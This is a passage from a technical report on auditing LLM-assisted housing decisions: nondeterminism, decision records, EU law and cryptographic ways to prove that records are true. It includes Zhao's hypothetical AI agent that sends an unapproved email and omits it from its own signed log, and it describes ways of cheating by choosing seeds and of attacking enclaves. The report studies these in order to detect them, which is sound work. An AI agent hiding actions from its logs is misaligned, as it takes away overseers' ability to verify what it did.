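Large search systems often use an approximate index, which links each vector to some of its neighbours so that a search can follow those links instead of comparing the query with every vector. The links depend on the order in which the vectors were added. Suzuki built such an index twice from identical vectors, the second time in reverse order, and only 5 of 33 queries returned the same six chunks in the same order. *Modular and Efficient Approximate Nearest Neighbors Search with Vectorium and kANNolo* (2026) also reports that adding the vectors in random order raised accuracy by about two percentage points on one dataset, but by only 0.12 on another.

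A more thorough search removed the differences between Suzuki's rebuilt indexes. The pipeline avoids such differences by comparing the requirement with every chunk, which is practical because there are only 4,977 chunks. An office with millions of passages might find that too slow.

Keyword search can also vary. In the search engine Elasticsearch, adding a document and then deleting it changed the keyword scores for all 33 queries, because the engine kept the deleted document in its word statistics. The top six results changed for only one query.

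Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *On The Reproducibility Limitations of RAG Systems*, seem to contradict some of this. They ran three embedding models and several kinds of index five times each and got identical results. However, they repeated the same job with fixed inputs and, for the indexes, fixed random seeds, whereas Suzuki changed the server's load and the order of the documents. The two studies are consistent if the variation comes from those changes.

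Wang and colleagues did find variation when they added about 2,000 documents to an index of about 8,000. The new documents displaced a fifth of the top 50 results on average, but the remaining results kept their order. A housing auditor who searches the office's current collection could therefore miss a passage that the model received, even if the search software is perfectly repeatable.

### Finding where a difference began

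Suzuki also made two changes that could be expected to affect the output. One was running the pipeline on an H100 GPU instead of the original RTX PRO 6000. The other was lowering vLLM's chunk budget, the maximum number of tokens it processes in one step, from 16,600 to 4,096. The table shows how many results differed from the reference run.

| Stage | Different GPU model | Smaller chunk budget, eight assessments at a time |
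|---|---|---|
| Extracted text | 10 of 337 documents, all with scanned pages | Not rerun |
| Vectors | All 337 documents | Not rerun |
| Retrieved passages | 126 of 776 assessments | None |
| Model's full output | 659 of 776 | 114 of 776 |
| Final label | 34 of 776 | 6 of 776 |

With the smaller budget, the passages and prompts matched but the outputs didn't, so the difference must have begun in the judgment stage. On the H100, the first mismatch came much earlier, with different vectors for every document. Yet 650 of the 776 assessments still had identical prompts, and 30 of the 34 label changes were among those 650, so those 30 arose after retrieval. An auditor who stopped at the first mismatched hash would have blamed the wrong stage for them. For each disputed label, auditors should look for the last point where the two runs still matched.

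The quote-checking rule also accounted for some of the changes. In 11 of the 34, it had overridden the model's label in one run but not the other. Only one assessment went from "Not satisfied" to "Satisfied", and none went the other way. The rest involved "Cannot determine", including one where the new output reached its length limit and had no label.

These two changes had different effects on repeatability. A second H100 machine reproduced the first H100 run exactly, so changing the GPU had produced different but stable results. With the smaller chunk budget and eight assessments at a time, two runs differed from each other on 143 outputs. Six labels differed from the reference in the first run and eight in the second. When Suzuki processed one assessment at a time, the smaller budget changed nothing.

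The likely reason is that several prompts had to share each step. The engine divided them differently depending on which requests were present, and batch-invariant mode didn't protect against that. Qin and colleagues had already found this weakness in an older Gemma model, including with the attention software that Suzuki used. Suzuki added the chunk-budget test only after reading their paper, and the pipeline might have other weaknesses that nobody has thought to test.

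If a rerun of the housing decision doesn't match the record, the auditor should therefore run it again under realistic load. If the two reruns match each other but not the record, the auditor's configuration or inputs probably differ from the office's. If the reruns also differ from each other, the auditor's engine isn't repeatable, and the auditor can conclude little about the office from the mismatch.

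### What the housing office would have to pin

Pinning means fixing and recording the exact version of a component so that someone can use it again. vLLM's *Reproducibility*, another page of the engine's documentation, promises repeatable results only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. Suzuki's results show that a pipeline needs a longer list:

| Part of the pipeline | What to pin | Evidence from the trial |
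|---|---|---|
| Text extraction | PDF software, OCR model, image resolution and batch-invariance setting | Text changed in 13 of 42 scanned documents without batch invariance |
| Embedding | Chunking rule, model, number format and method of batching | Vectors changed for nearly every document under load |
| Search | Documents searched, scoring rule and tie-breaks, plus the index itself if it is approximate | Reversing the build order changed the results of 28 of 33 queries |
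| Prompt | Template and set of permitted labels | Not tested separately |
| Model | Exact weights, including any quantisation | Not tested separately |
| Engine | Version, batch-invariance setting, chunk budget and limit on simultaneous requests | A smaller chunk budget changed 6 to 8 labels |
| Hardware | GPU model, driver and CUDA version | Another GPU model changed 34 labels |
| Quote checking | Matching rule and the rule for changing labels | The rule was involved in 11 of those 34 changes |

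Suzuki's pipeline records the models, libraries and settings for each component, but not its own source code. During the study, Suzuki changed the extraction code to fix a fault that made it stall, and the extracted text stayed the same. Another edit might change the text without changing anything in these records, so an auditor would also want the code version. The housing office would also need to pin its sampler and record its seeds, because it runs its model at temperature 1 and the trial tested the judgment stage only at temperature 0.

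### Records that outlast their hardware

EU rules require manufacturers to keep technical documentation for a medical device for at least ten years, or fifteen if the device is implantable. A particular GPU may be hard to find by then. Even today, Suzuki couldn't run the pipeline's configuration on an A100, an older data-centre GPU, because that GPU doesn't support one of the number formats.

Hosted models can disappear much sooner. On June 2, 2026, OpenAI gave notice that it would shut down one of its image models on December 1. With an open-weight model, the operator can at least keep the weights file. Suzuki recommends archiving the weights, drivers and packaged software with the records, along with the outputs, which may be all that remains usable once the hardware is gone.

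When the hardware has to change, the operator can rerun its stored cases on the new machine and list every assessment that differs. Judging all 776 cases took about 20 minutes and cost roughly $0.76 in rented GPU time. An assessment that changes from "Satisfied" to "Cannot determine" only because the GPU changed is fragile, and an expert should probably look at it again. The new run can't replace the old record, because it doesn't show what the expert saw when making the original judgment.

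### Repeating a wrong answer

Suzuki didn't measure how often the assessments were right. Reproducing an output doesn't show that it is correct. In the infusion-pump test, all four runs produced the same eight outputs that the software couldn't parse. The quote check can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that the label is correct, since both quotations in the blood glucose example could be genuine while supporting opposite labels.

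*Where Does an On-Device Prescription Reader Lose Medications?* (Jayaraman, 2026) gives a clearer case of repeatable failure. The study tested a phone app that photographs a prescription and lists the medications on it. Jayaraman stored the photographs and extracted text, verified that the model's output was deterministic, and replayed the same inputs through different versions of the software. The original version found only 8% of the medications, and none of the 45 handwritten ones.

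The replays were still useful because they showed where the app lost each medication. Of the 45 handwritten medications, 43 never reached the language model in readable form, largely because of a fault in the code that cropped lines from the photograph. For typed prescriptions, the model caused 22 of 25 misses. After Jayaraman fixed the cropping, switched to a larger model and made other changes, the app found 67% of the medications in the same photographs.

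Jayaraman could count these errors because the study used invented prescriptions for which the correct medications were known. The housing auditor has no known correct answers to compare the model's output against.

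## What a decision record must contain

A decision record is a stored account of one decision that should let other people explain, check and challenge it. Much of what an auditor of the housing decision needs exists only while the software is running. The office can look up its system prompt afterwards, but nobody can recover a random seed that the software never saved. The office therefore has to decide what to store before anyone complains.

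Publishing a large number of decisions doesn't make up for fields missing from their records. *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents discriminate when they act, comes with all 7,909 decisions its models made. All but one of the models ran on hosted services. The software used to reach them had no setting for temperature or seed, and the saved traces don't contain the values the services used, so nobody can rerun the hosted models' decisions exactly.

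### The fields an audit depends on

The next two tables show a completed record for the housing application, with invented values and shortened hashes. The last column gives the audit step that fails if the office leaves the field out. The first table covers the inputs and the model's computation.

| Field | Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4,000 token IDs, in full | Scoring, replay and every other test of the model |
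| Application | Three scanned pages (hash 4be1…) and the text the software extracted from them | Checking whether the software misread a document |
| Retrieved passages | Six texts in order, each with its source, version and hash; the second is "Income limits", version 7 | Replacing a passage, and checking whether its rule was in force |
| System prompt and chat template | Versions 19 and 3, with hashes | Rebuilding the prompt after changing a fact |
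| Weights | Hash 77d0…, 16-bit, no adapter | Checking that the claimed model produced the output |
| Engine | Hash c95e…, batch-invariant mode on, chunk budget 8,192 tokens | Exact replay |
| Hardware | One H100 GPU, with driver and CUDA versions | Exact replay |
| Sampling | Temperature 1, top-p 1, no token filter or bias | Estimating how often the model refuses |
| Seed | 5820931, with the sampler's version | Checking the label against the random draw |
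| Logits | "Not eligible" 12.125, "Eligible" 12.0625 | Telling a rounding difference from a larger one |
| Raw output | "Not eligible", one token ID | Finding parser errors, and testing any written reason |

The record includes the input both as tokens and as documents, because the token list alone doesn't show which document a passage came from or whether the income limit in it was still valid.

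The engine and hardware rows are based on Suzuki's trial. On an engine without batch invariance, the office would also need a row for the batch size at every step.

Thousands of decisions will share the same weights, engine and system prompt. The office can describe these once, in a configuration file, and refer to that file in each record. *AgentFairBench* does something similar with its test profiles, where each decision has a profile's identifier and a separate file has the hash. If someone replaced the shared file, the meaning of every record that refers to it would change. Including the file's hash in each record would expose the replacement and takes only 32 bytes.

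The second table covers what happened after the model printed its label. The applicant received a one-off bonus, and the office had to decide whether to count it as income. The applicant earns €2,040 a month without the bonus and €2,140 with it, and the limit is €2,100.

| Field | Entry | What fails without it |
|---|---|---|
| Parser | Version 4, exact match with a permitted label; result "Not eligible" | Separating a parsing error from the model's answer |
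| Later rules | Rule R2: an officer must confirm every refusal | Replaying the steps after the model |
| Human step | Officer 31 saw the label, the six passages and the 51.6%; opened the case at 10:51 and confirmed at 11:08 | Finding out who approved or changed the label, and what they knew |
| Question at issue | Does the bonus count as income? | Explaining why the case needed a judgment |
| Decision and reason | Refused for the 2026 allocation round, because income with the bonus is over the limit | Testing whether the stated reason affected the result |
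| Authority | A housing officer, under section 2 of the income rules, version 7 | Checking whether the decision was lawful |
| Limits | The refusal doesn't establish that the applicant gave false information | Stopping others from reading too much into it |
| Conditions | The limit stays at €2,100 and the payslips are correct | Noticing that the refusal no longer holds |
| Replay | Anyone with the inputs can repeat the software's steps, but not the officer's judgment | Knowing what a rerun could settle |
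| Times | Model run 10:42, decision 11:08, record written 11:08 | Finding the rules in force, and spotting a reason that someone wrote later |
| Challenge | To the review panel within 28 days, for a wrong fact or a wrong reading of the rules | Challenging the decision |

The steps after the model are usually ordinary code, so an auditor can replay them even when the model's output isn't repeatable. *Anchor and Check* (Chejarla, 2026) tested a design of this kind. A model answers a question, and one or two further calls check the answer with a different prompt or model. A fixed function then turns the answers into one of five outcomes, and the software acts only if the outcome is "agree". The hosted service that ran the models didn't give repeatable answers, but anyone with the recorded answers can recompute the outcome. In its strict form, the design handled 70% of items automatically and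 still acted on 16% of the errors.

The entry for the human step has to include what the officer saw, because an officer who saw only the label can hardly have checked it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) makes a similar point with a hypothetical hospital where software drafts follow-up plans. When follow-ups start to come late, investigators need to know how often doctors accepted the drafts with hardly any edits. If Officer 31 confirmed 200 refusals in a row, each within seconds of opening it, the model was in effect making the decisions.

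Staff who know an auditor will read such entries may change how they fill them in. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) cites a survey of 100 practitioners by Chappidi and colleagues. Most of those who said record-keeping had changed their organisation thought the change was positive, but some described colleagues who adjusted the timing or content of records, or falsified them. In one account, people changed records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards. The housing office's software should therefore record the times and the contents of the officer's screen automatically, and leave the officer to write only the reason.

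### Storage, privacy and trade secrets

A record like this is small, about 40 kilobytes for a prompt of 4,000 tokens. This assumes four bytes per token ID, four characters of prompt text per token, and 8 kilobytes for everything else. An office that labels 300 applications a day, 250 days a year, would fill 3 gigabytes a year. Five years of records would take up less space than the 16-bit weights of an 8-billion-parameter model.

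Optional items take up more storage than the basic fields. With a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens, keeping every logit behind the label would add 262 kilobytes per decision, or almost 20 gigabytes a year. The scans take up the most space, at 1.5 megabytes per application (three pages of half a megabyte each), or over 110 gigabytes a year.

Privacy is a harder problem than storage, since the prompt contains the applicant's income, debts and family circumstances. Nakrani (2026), in *AuditWeave*, suggests storing a hash in place of a confidential document, so the office can later prove exactly which bytes it used. But an auditor can't run a model on a hash, so somebody has to keep the original to make it possible to replay the decision or test how a changed fact would have affected it. A hash also protects short text poorly, because anyone who knows the format can hash every plausible monthly income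 and see which one matches.

Redaction interferes with the audit too. If one of the six passages names another tenant, removing the name changes the tokens, so the auditor would be testing a slightly different prompt. The office could give the applicant the redacted text and let an auditor bound by confidentiality work with the original. Ojewale and colleagues propose a similar split, with hashes and redacted summaries in the main log and fuller logs under stricter access.

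Trade secrets can prevent an applicant from examining a decision at all. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) mentions an Australian applicant who couldn't find out how an automated system calculated rental subsidies, because the system came from another company and was protected intellectual property. Open weights remove part of this obstacle, since the office can identify the model by its hash and anyone can download it. A provider may still want to keep its adapters or its changes to the engine secret. Ojewale and colleagues suggest that such a company publish a signed reference to an entry in its private log, with hashes and a few harmless details. An auditor could then check that the entry exists and is unchanged, but couldn't rerun a decision that used a secret adapter.

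### Recording the whole process

A record of the model's part alone can lead an auditor to the wrong cause. Cobbe and colleagues argue for "reviewability", which they base on English administrative law. English courts treat a public decision as a process that begins before anyone decides and extends to the consequences. Records should likewise start when an organisation commissions a system and continue through its design, testing, use and any later investigation. Organisations often omit the human side because nobody thinks it will matter, which Cobbe and colleagues call "unwitting opacity". In the housing case, the logits alone would suggest that the model was indecisive, but the bigger mistake may have been the office's choice, months earlier, to permit only two labels, neither of them "Cannot determine".

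They also warn against recording and disclosing everything, which creates privacy risks and can bury the useful parts. Which parts are useful depends on the reader. The applicant needs to know the reason for the decision and how to challenge it, and will have little use for 4,000 token IDs.

Two of the same researchers had earlier helped develop a way to follow data through such a process. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) adapted methods that scientists use to record where their data came from and how they processed it. The aim was to trace what went into a decision, what followed from it, and which organisations were involved. *Towards an accountable Internet of Things* (Norval, Cobbe and Singh, 2021) includes system settings, business processes and workflow state among the things to capture.

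Singh and colleagues point out that organisations usually lose sight of data once it leaves their own systems, so a reading from one faulty sensor can cause trouble far away without anyone seeing the connection. If the office takes the applicant's income from another agency's database, an error there could go unnoticed in the same way. Another agency's software might also use the office's "Not eligible" label when it assesses a request for rent support. If the review panel overturns the refusal, the office needs to know who received the label so that it can tell them.

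### Four uses and ten questions

Cobbe and colleagues leave the format of an individual record to later work, and Brandes proposes one. Brandes calls a record sufficient if it is true and if people can use it, together with the material it refers to but nothing else, to explain the outcome, see how far anyone may rely on the decision, derive it again (or see exactly why that is impossible), and challenge it.

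Brandes argues from these four uses that a record must answer ten questions. Brandes supports each question with a removal test, checking whether any of the uses fails when a record answers only the other nine. If the housing record didn't list the conditions, for example, a reader couldn't tell that the refusal should be reconsidered once the office raises the income limit. The test doesn't prove that the list is complete, and Brandes had already designed a record format and wrote the questions with it in mind.

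Brandes also separates four properties of a record:

- **Conformance** is what software can check: the fields are there, they have something in them, and they don't contradict each other.
- **Adequacy** means that the answers are specific enough to use, which only a reader can judge.
- **Fidelity** means that the record is true, and checking this takes evidence from outside the record.
- **Merits** are about whether the decision was right. A record can be sufficient even if the decision was wrong.

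Software checks are easy to pass. Brandes's earlier format has a schema, a file that specifies which fields a record must have, and a record passed it with all 19 answer fields empty. Brandes also made 164 records with one deliberate defect each, and the schema accepted 113 of them, but that number means little because Brandes designed the defects to get past it. The format's own five example records are stronger evidence. All of them passed the schema and three stricter checks, even though they came from a template and gave the same instructions for challenging a data label as for challenging the admission of a piece of software.

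Such checks missed the problems in two further records. In the first, Brandes had changed a dissenting vote to agreement in a true record. It passed every check, and only a log written by somebody else could expose the change. The second accurately recorded a wrong decision, in which a system had taken a change made before a medical study began and applied a rule meant for changes made afterwards. This record also passed, but a reader could find the mistake by applying the stated rule to the listed evidence. Similarly, if the housing record includes the passage with the outdated income limit and its version number, the applicant's adviser can see that the office had already replaced that passage.

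### Twenty-five real statements of reasons

Brandes then applied the questions to a format designed by others, the statement of reasons required by Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Companies that host content must send users this statement when they restrict a post or an account. It must describe the restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territory. It must also give the facts, any use of automation, the legal or contractual ground, why the content falls under that ground, and how to seek redress. Online platforms submit these statements, without personal data, to a public database, which listed more than 4.7 billion of them in November 2026.

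Brandes drew one statement from each of 25 platforms, had a language model grade the answers, and checked the grades.

| Question | Uses that need it | Does the database format cover it? | Full answers in 25 statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did someone assert, and who? | Explain, derive, challenge | Partly | 7 |
| Why wasn't the matter already settled? | Explain, rely | No | 0 |
| What material did the decision rest on? | Explain, derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
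| Who or what decided? | Explain, challenge | Yes | 25 |
| Under which rule, and how did it apply? | Explain, derive, challenge | Yes | 7 |
| What was the result, and where and how long does it hold? | All four | Yes | 25 |
| What does the result not establish? | Rely | Partly | 0 |
| What must stay true for it to hold? | Rely, challenge | No | 1 |
| Can anyone derive it again? | Derive | No | 0 |
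| Where and on what grounds can someone challenge it? | Challenge | No | 0 |

Of the 25 statements, 18 had no free text explaining why the item broke the rule, although the format has a field for this. If only a fact about the particular item counts as an explanation, 24 had none. The exception was a statement about a browser extension that requested two permissions it didn't use. One platform filled the required field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". In another statement, the team admitted that it didn't know the date of the content and had entered the date of the decision so that the upload would work.

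The zero for challenges doesn't show that the platforms broke the law, because the public database has no field for redress and Brandes didn't examine the statements that users received, which must include redress information. The sample is also small, and 23 of the 25 statements come from a single day. Still, the housing office should expect staff to put something in every compulsory field, whether or not it is informative. It can look for uninformative entries by comparing reasons across many records. If 400 refusals have the same sentence as their reason, a person should reread some of those cases.

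### What other formats record

Ojewale and colleagues' audit trail covers a system's whole life, logging training runs, evaluations, deployments and settings changes, along with human decisions such as approvals and waivers. If someone changed the housing office's prompt on the morning of the refusal, the trail would show who had approved the change. The trail would not be enough to replay the decision exactly, because Ojewale and colleagues don't aim to preserve "every low-level knob". Their demonstration software stores hashes of requests and responses, with an optional short preview.

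Nakrani's AuditWeave records the events that lead to a single conclusion. The events are of six types: source, retrieval, transformation, inference, decision and attestation, which is a person's sign-off. Each event links to the ones it depends on, so a reviewer can start from a conclusion such as "Not eligible" and follow the links back through the model's output and the search to the original documents. Recording an event took about 22 microseconds in testing, far less time than a model takes to answer, so speed is no reason to leave events out. The design relies on whoever records the events to do so honestly.

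Abak (2026), in *AIREP*, separates four things that a single log entry can blur together: a decision, the resulting instruction, the action someone takes, and the effect someone observes. For the housing office, a refusal in the database doesn't prove that anyone sent the letter, and sending it doesn't prove that the applicant received it. Each AIREP record must also state what it doesn't cover. But the protocol doesn't require a copy of the policy as it stood on the day of the decision, so an auditor might learn the name of the income rule without getting its text.

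The decision records in Chernov's *Brain API* (2026) include the policy version, the circumstances at the time, and the options the system considered and rejected. In a test on rules for admitting software to a computing cluster, an auditor could answer all six of Chernov's audit questions from these records, but only two from an ordinary admission log. The auditor could also rederive every decision from its record alone, which is much easier for fixed rules than for a language model.

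AuditWeave, AIREP and the audit trail from Ojewale and colleagues all allow extra fields. The housing office could adopt one of them and add its token list, seed and engine settings.

### Who must keep records, and who can see them

If the housing office is in the EU and its system counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, Article 12 of the Act requires the system's provider to build in automatic logging. As Ojewale and colleagues describe it, the logs should allow regulators to verify that a system operated as intended and met its legal obligations. This duty has not started yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to August 2, 2028 for AI covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I. The duties to keep the logs, in Articles 19 and 26(6), start on the same dates.

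Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on August 2, 2030. A public housing office that installs its system before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change its design might therefore have more than three years from now before the logging rules apply to it.

Article 86 of the AI Act gives the applicant a separate right to ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions that an organisation bases on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers them harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The 2026 regulation didn't postpone Article 86, which has applied since August 2, 2026. But the rules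 that classify systems as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it isn't clear whether the applicant could use the right today.

Even when the right applies, it entitles the applicant only to an explanation. Its wording doesn't mention the prompt, the seed or a rerun, and the contents listed in Article 17 of the Digital Services Act don't include a rerun either. An applicant who wants an outsider to test the decision will usually need the office's cooperation or a more powerful ally.

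Public bodies that protect fundamental rights, including the right to non-discrimination, could be such an ally. Under the amended Article 77, they can ask the market surveillance authority, which enforces the AI Act, for documents created or maintained under the Act if they need them for their work. The authority must obtain the documents from the provider or the office where necessary. Such a body might see records that the office would refuse to show the applicant. But there may be few documents to request until the logging and documentation duties begin.

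If an outside provider runs the model, the office may not have the engine settings. Singh and colleagues note that when an organisation hires a company to process personal data, the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, requires their contract to provide for audits. The office could use the audit clause to request the settings and logs, and add them to its own records.

For public bodies, it also matters when the reasons were written. According to Brandes, US courts judge an agency on the grounds it gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on those grounds but may not add new ones. If a housing officer asked the model to justify a refusal only after a complaint, the result would be the kind of after-the-fact reasoning these courts distrust. One of Brandes's checks flags any record created more than 24 hours after the decision, although a false timestamp would defeat it.

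The office must also decide when to delete the record. Keeping personal data indefinitely puts applicants at risk, but deleting the prompt while a challenge is still possible would destroy the applicant's best evidence. The office could keep everything until the last deadline for a challenge has passed, then delete the personal data but keep the configuration, the rule versions and the outcome. If it later discovered that its search component had been retrieving an outdated income limit, it could still count the refusals that might be affected but could not rerun them.

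## Proving that the record is true and complete

The housing office writes its own decision record, so an auditor who relies on the record is relying on the office. Cryptography, special hardware and outside witnesses can replace some of that trust, but each supports only part of what the auditor wants to know. There are four separate claims to check:

- **Nobody altered the record.** The refusal on file today is the one the office stored on the day.
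- **Nothing is missing.** If the record shows one run of the model for this application, there was only one.
- **The stated computation ran.** The named model produced "Not eligible" from the recorded tokens and seed.
- **The inputs were genuine.** The payslip came from the employer, and the income limit came from the rules in force.

### Signatures, hash chains and public logs

The office signs its records using a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which anyone can have. Software hashes the record and uses the private key to compute a signature from the hash. An auditor hashes the record again and uses the public key to check the signature against the new hash. If someone without the private key changes "Not eligible" to "Eligible", the check fails.

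AIREP, Abak's protocol for decision records, works this way. It also specifies exactly how software must write out a record before hashing it, because two programs may store the same fields in a different order and get different hashes. The auditor has to get the office's public key from somewhere other than the record, since a forger could put their own key in the record.

A signature protects a record from changes but not from deletion. In a hash chain, each record also includes the hash of the one before it:

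h_n = H(record n, h_(n−1))

Here H is the hash function. If someone deletes record 200, record 201's hash no longer matches the record before it. But the office has the private key, so it could delete record 200, recompute every later hash and sign everything again. It could also cut records off the end of the chain, and the remaining hashes would still match.

To rule this out, someone outside the office has to keep a copy of the chain's latest hash. In AIREP, a witness signs a statement that gives the time and the chain's identity, length and latest hash. The witness must be someone the auditor accepts as independent of the office. Having a different key isn't enough, because one person can hold two keys.

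A public append-only log, or transparency log, lets anyone act as the witness. The log's operator hashes each record, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash, the root, is left. Changing any record changes the root. To show that a record is in the log, the operator supplies the neighbouring hashes on its path to the root. For the 75,000 decisions the office makes in a year, that takes 17 hashes, or 544 bytes. The operator can also prove that today's log contains all of yesterday's. Readers still need to compare the roots they receive, because a dishonest operator could show different logs to different people.

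The log needs only hashes, so it can be public without exposing the applicants' data, as long as each record includes a long random string that makes its contents impossible to guess. If the office publishes the hash of the refusal at 11:08, an auditor can later confirm that the record existed by then and hasn't changed since, but the record may still have been false at 11:08. Abak points out that anyone who controls a valid key can sign a well-formed false report, and that even AIREP's highest level of assurance doesn't establish that a record is true.

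### Why an intact log can be incomplete

None of these methods can reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, illustrates this with an invented firm whose AI agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. The agent's log for March is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. It lists three external emails with attachments, but the firm's mail gateway, which handles all outgoing email, recorded four from the agent's account.

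Zhao also proves that no amount of signing would help. The agent might have sent only three approved emails in March, or it might also have sent a fourth without approval and left it out of the log. The log would be identical in both cases, including its signatures and hashes, but the firm's claim would be true only in the first. So nobody can confirm the claim by reading only this log. Zhao cites an experiment with 28 planted omissions and fabrications. A hash chain on the log that the agent's software kept about itself exposed none of them, while a log kept outside that software exposed all 28.

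One email that clearly broke the policy is enough to refute the claim, but confirming it takes evidence that covers every email, such as a complete record kept by a second writer whom the audited party doesn't control. Missing evidence doesn't prove a violation. In another of Zhao's examples, the firm lost an hour of its approvals log while moving its data. An auditor can't tell whether a person had approved an email sent in that hour, so the right verdict is "undecidable", and the lost log is a separate failing. Brandes relies on Zhao's result to separate whether a record is true from whether it has the right form.

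Under Zhao's definition, a claim is auditable only if four things are settled before anyone looks at the evidence: the policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. "Our housing decisions are fair" would not meet this definition. The office could instead claim that for every application received in 2026, it ran the model exactly once with version 19 of the system prompt, and that an officer confirmed any refusal before the letter went out.

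Checking this claim would take several second writers:

- Another department could run the application portal, number each application and give the applicant a receipt. A deleted case would then leave a gap in the numbers.
- If an outside provider runs the model, its billing log counts the requests. Five requests for an application with one recorded run would expose the other four.
- The company that prints the letters has its own list of refusals.

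If the office runs the model on its own server, it may be the only party recording the runs, and an official can then rerun the model without leaving any trace outside the office.

Approvals also need to be recorded independently. In Zhao's example, the policy requires an earlier approval, recorded by a separate server, that specifies the recipient and the hash of the attachment. Clicking "confirm" in the agent's own chat window doesn't count. In the same way, a system outside the housing team's control could store Officer 31's confirmation with the hash of the record the officer approved. That would show that someone using the officer's account approved this exact record, but not that they understood it.

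Zhao's proofs assume that the second writer is accurate and that the audited party can't influence it. Zhao has not yet tested the method on real records.

### Stopping an official from choosing the seed

Hidden runs are a serious problem when the model samples at random. Suppose an official wants to approve a friend's application, and it happens to have the same logits as the one in the housing case. Each seed gives "Eligible" with a probability of 48.4%. If the official can try five seeds, the chance of getting it at least once is

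1 − 0.516^5 = 96.3%

If someone runs the model several times and files only one run, every replay of that run will match, as the first section explained. Nobody has altered the record, and the stated computation did run. The record is misleading only because it leaves out the failed attempts.

Clearer cases are also at risk. The seed doesn't affect the logits behind a one-word label, so the official can compute them once and then test each seed with very little computation. Even if the model gave "Eligible" a probability of one in a million, there would be a 95% chance that at least one of three million seeds produced it, and a GPU could test that many in minutes.

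A commitment prevents the official from changing the seed later. The office picks a seed s and a long random string k, and publishes

c = H(s, k, case number)

After the decision, the decision-maker reveals the seed s and the random string k, and anyone can recompute the hash c. Finding a different seed that gives the same hash is practically impossible. The random string keeps anyone from guessing the seed before it is revealed. This matters because an applicant who knew the seed could keep rewording their application until the model approved it.

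The office has to publish this commitment before it sees the application, because otherwise it could test seeds first and commit to one that gives the decision it wants. One way to do this is to publish commitments for all of next month's case numbers. But an official who knows the seeds and assigns the numbers could still give the friend a case number with a favorable seed.

It is safer to derive the seed from a number that the office can't predict or influence:

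seed = H(R, case number)

R could come from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes a new random number at fixed times. The portal first assigns the case number, then the office publishes a hash of the finished prompt and the configuration, and finally the beacon publishes R. Anyone can then compute the seed, which nobody could have chosen. The official gets only one draw, so the friend's chance is back to 48.4%. The friend could get another draw by applying again, but the portal would show both applications.

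In the law review article *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues proposed using commitments and verifiable randomness so that organisations could show the "procedural regularity" of their automated decisions. This means that an organisation applied the same rule to everyone, fixed it in advance, and could not influence any random choices. One of their examples is the US visa lottery. With zero-knowledge proofs (explained below), an organisation can show procedural regularity without publishing the rule.

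*Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a system for proving what a model computed, derives the seed from the prompt, the decoding settings, a commitment to the weights and a random number supplied by the client. In the housing case, the applicant could supply the number. Solberg points out that a server could refuse to answer until the client sends a new number that produces a seed its operator wants. To guard against this, clients can count refusals or send their number only after the server has committed to answering.

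Including the prompt in the seed is safe when the client writes the prompt, but here the office writes it. An official who already knows the random number can get a new seed by adding a single space to the prompt, and five harmless edits give the same 96% chance as five seeds. If the seed depends only on R and the case number, all versions of the prompt use the same draw. In the earlier example, deleting the line about rent arrears lowers the probability of refusal from 51.6% to 42.6%. An official who can choose between the two versions after seeing the results gets "Eligible" 57% of the time with a shared seed and 78% of the time with separate seeds.

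Publishing the prompt's hash before R is known prevents this kind of choice, but the official can still prepare several prompts, compute the logits for each, and commit to the one most favourable to the friend. To catch this, an auditor has to rebuild the prompt from the application and the office's rules. That works if text extraction and search are exactly repeatable, as in Suzuki's pipeline.

Fixing the seed also makes Token-DiFR, the seed-based check described earlier, more informative. Karvonen and colleagues note that a shared seed leaves a provider almost no freedom in choosing tokens.

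### Trusted hardware

Some processors can run a program in an enclave, an area isolated from the rest of the machine and even from its owner. Remote attestation lets an auditor elsewhere check which program is inside:

1. The auditor sends a random number, so that the office can't reuse an old answer.
2. The chip hashes the software as it loads. The result is called the measurement.
3. The chip signs the measurement and the random number with a key certified by the manufacturer.
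4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the software they expect.

The auditor needs a reproducible build to tell which source code an enclave's measurement belongs to. The measurement may also exclude the weights if the program loads them later. *Verifiable AI Inference* (dcolley, 2026) mentions Tinfoil Modelwrap, a product that ties the enclave's measurement to a commitment to the weights. To cover a single decision, the program inside the enclave must also sign the prompt, seed and output of that run.

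Attestation can provide evidence from the day of the decision, which a later rerun can't. Its overhead is also low. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) cites about 20% on NVIDIA's H100, though it notes that only certain hardware supports attestation. But attestation doesn't stop an official from running the enclave five times and filing only one result. The program would have to count its runs for each case number and keep the count when someone restarts the machine.

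The auditor has to trust the manufacturer, its handling of the keys, the chip's firmware and the program inside the enclave. Researchers have repeatedly broken enclaves by inferring secrets from the timing of memory accesses, exploiting firmware faults or attaching equipment to the memory. An attacker who extracts a signing key can forge attestations for programs that never ran. Manufacturers can fix some of these weaknesses with updates, so an auditor should reject attestations from outdated versions.

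According to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, the H100's declared threat model leaves out sophisticated physical attacks. This is a gap if the housing office owns the server, because the people under suspicion may have access to the machine. A data centre whose operator has no interest in the outcome would be a better place for the server.

### Proving the computation mathematically

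Cryptographic proofs don't require trust in a chip. The provider publishes a commitment to the weights W and later proves that the output is y = F(W, x, r) for the prompt x and the seed r. If the proof is zero-knowledge, it reveals only that this statement is true, so the weights can stay secret.

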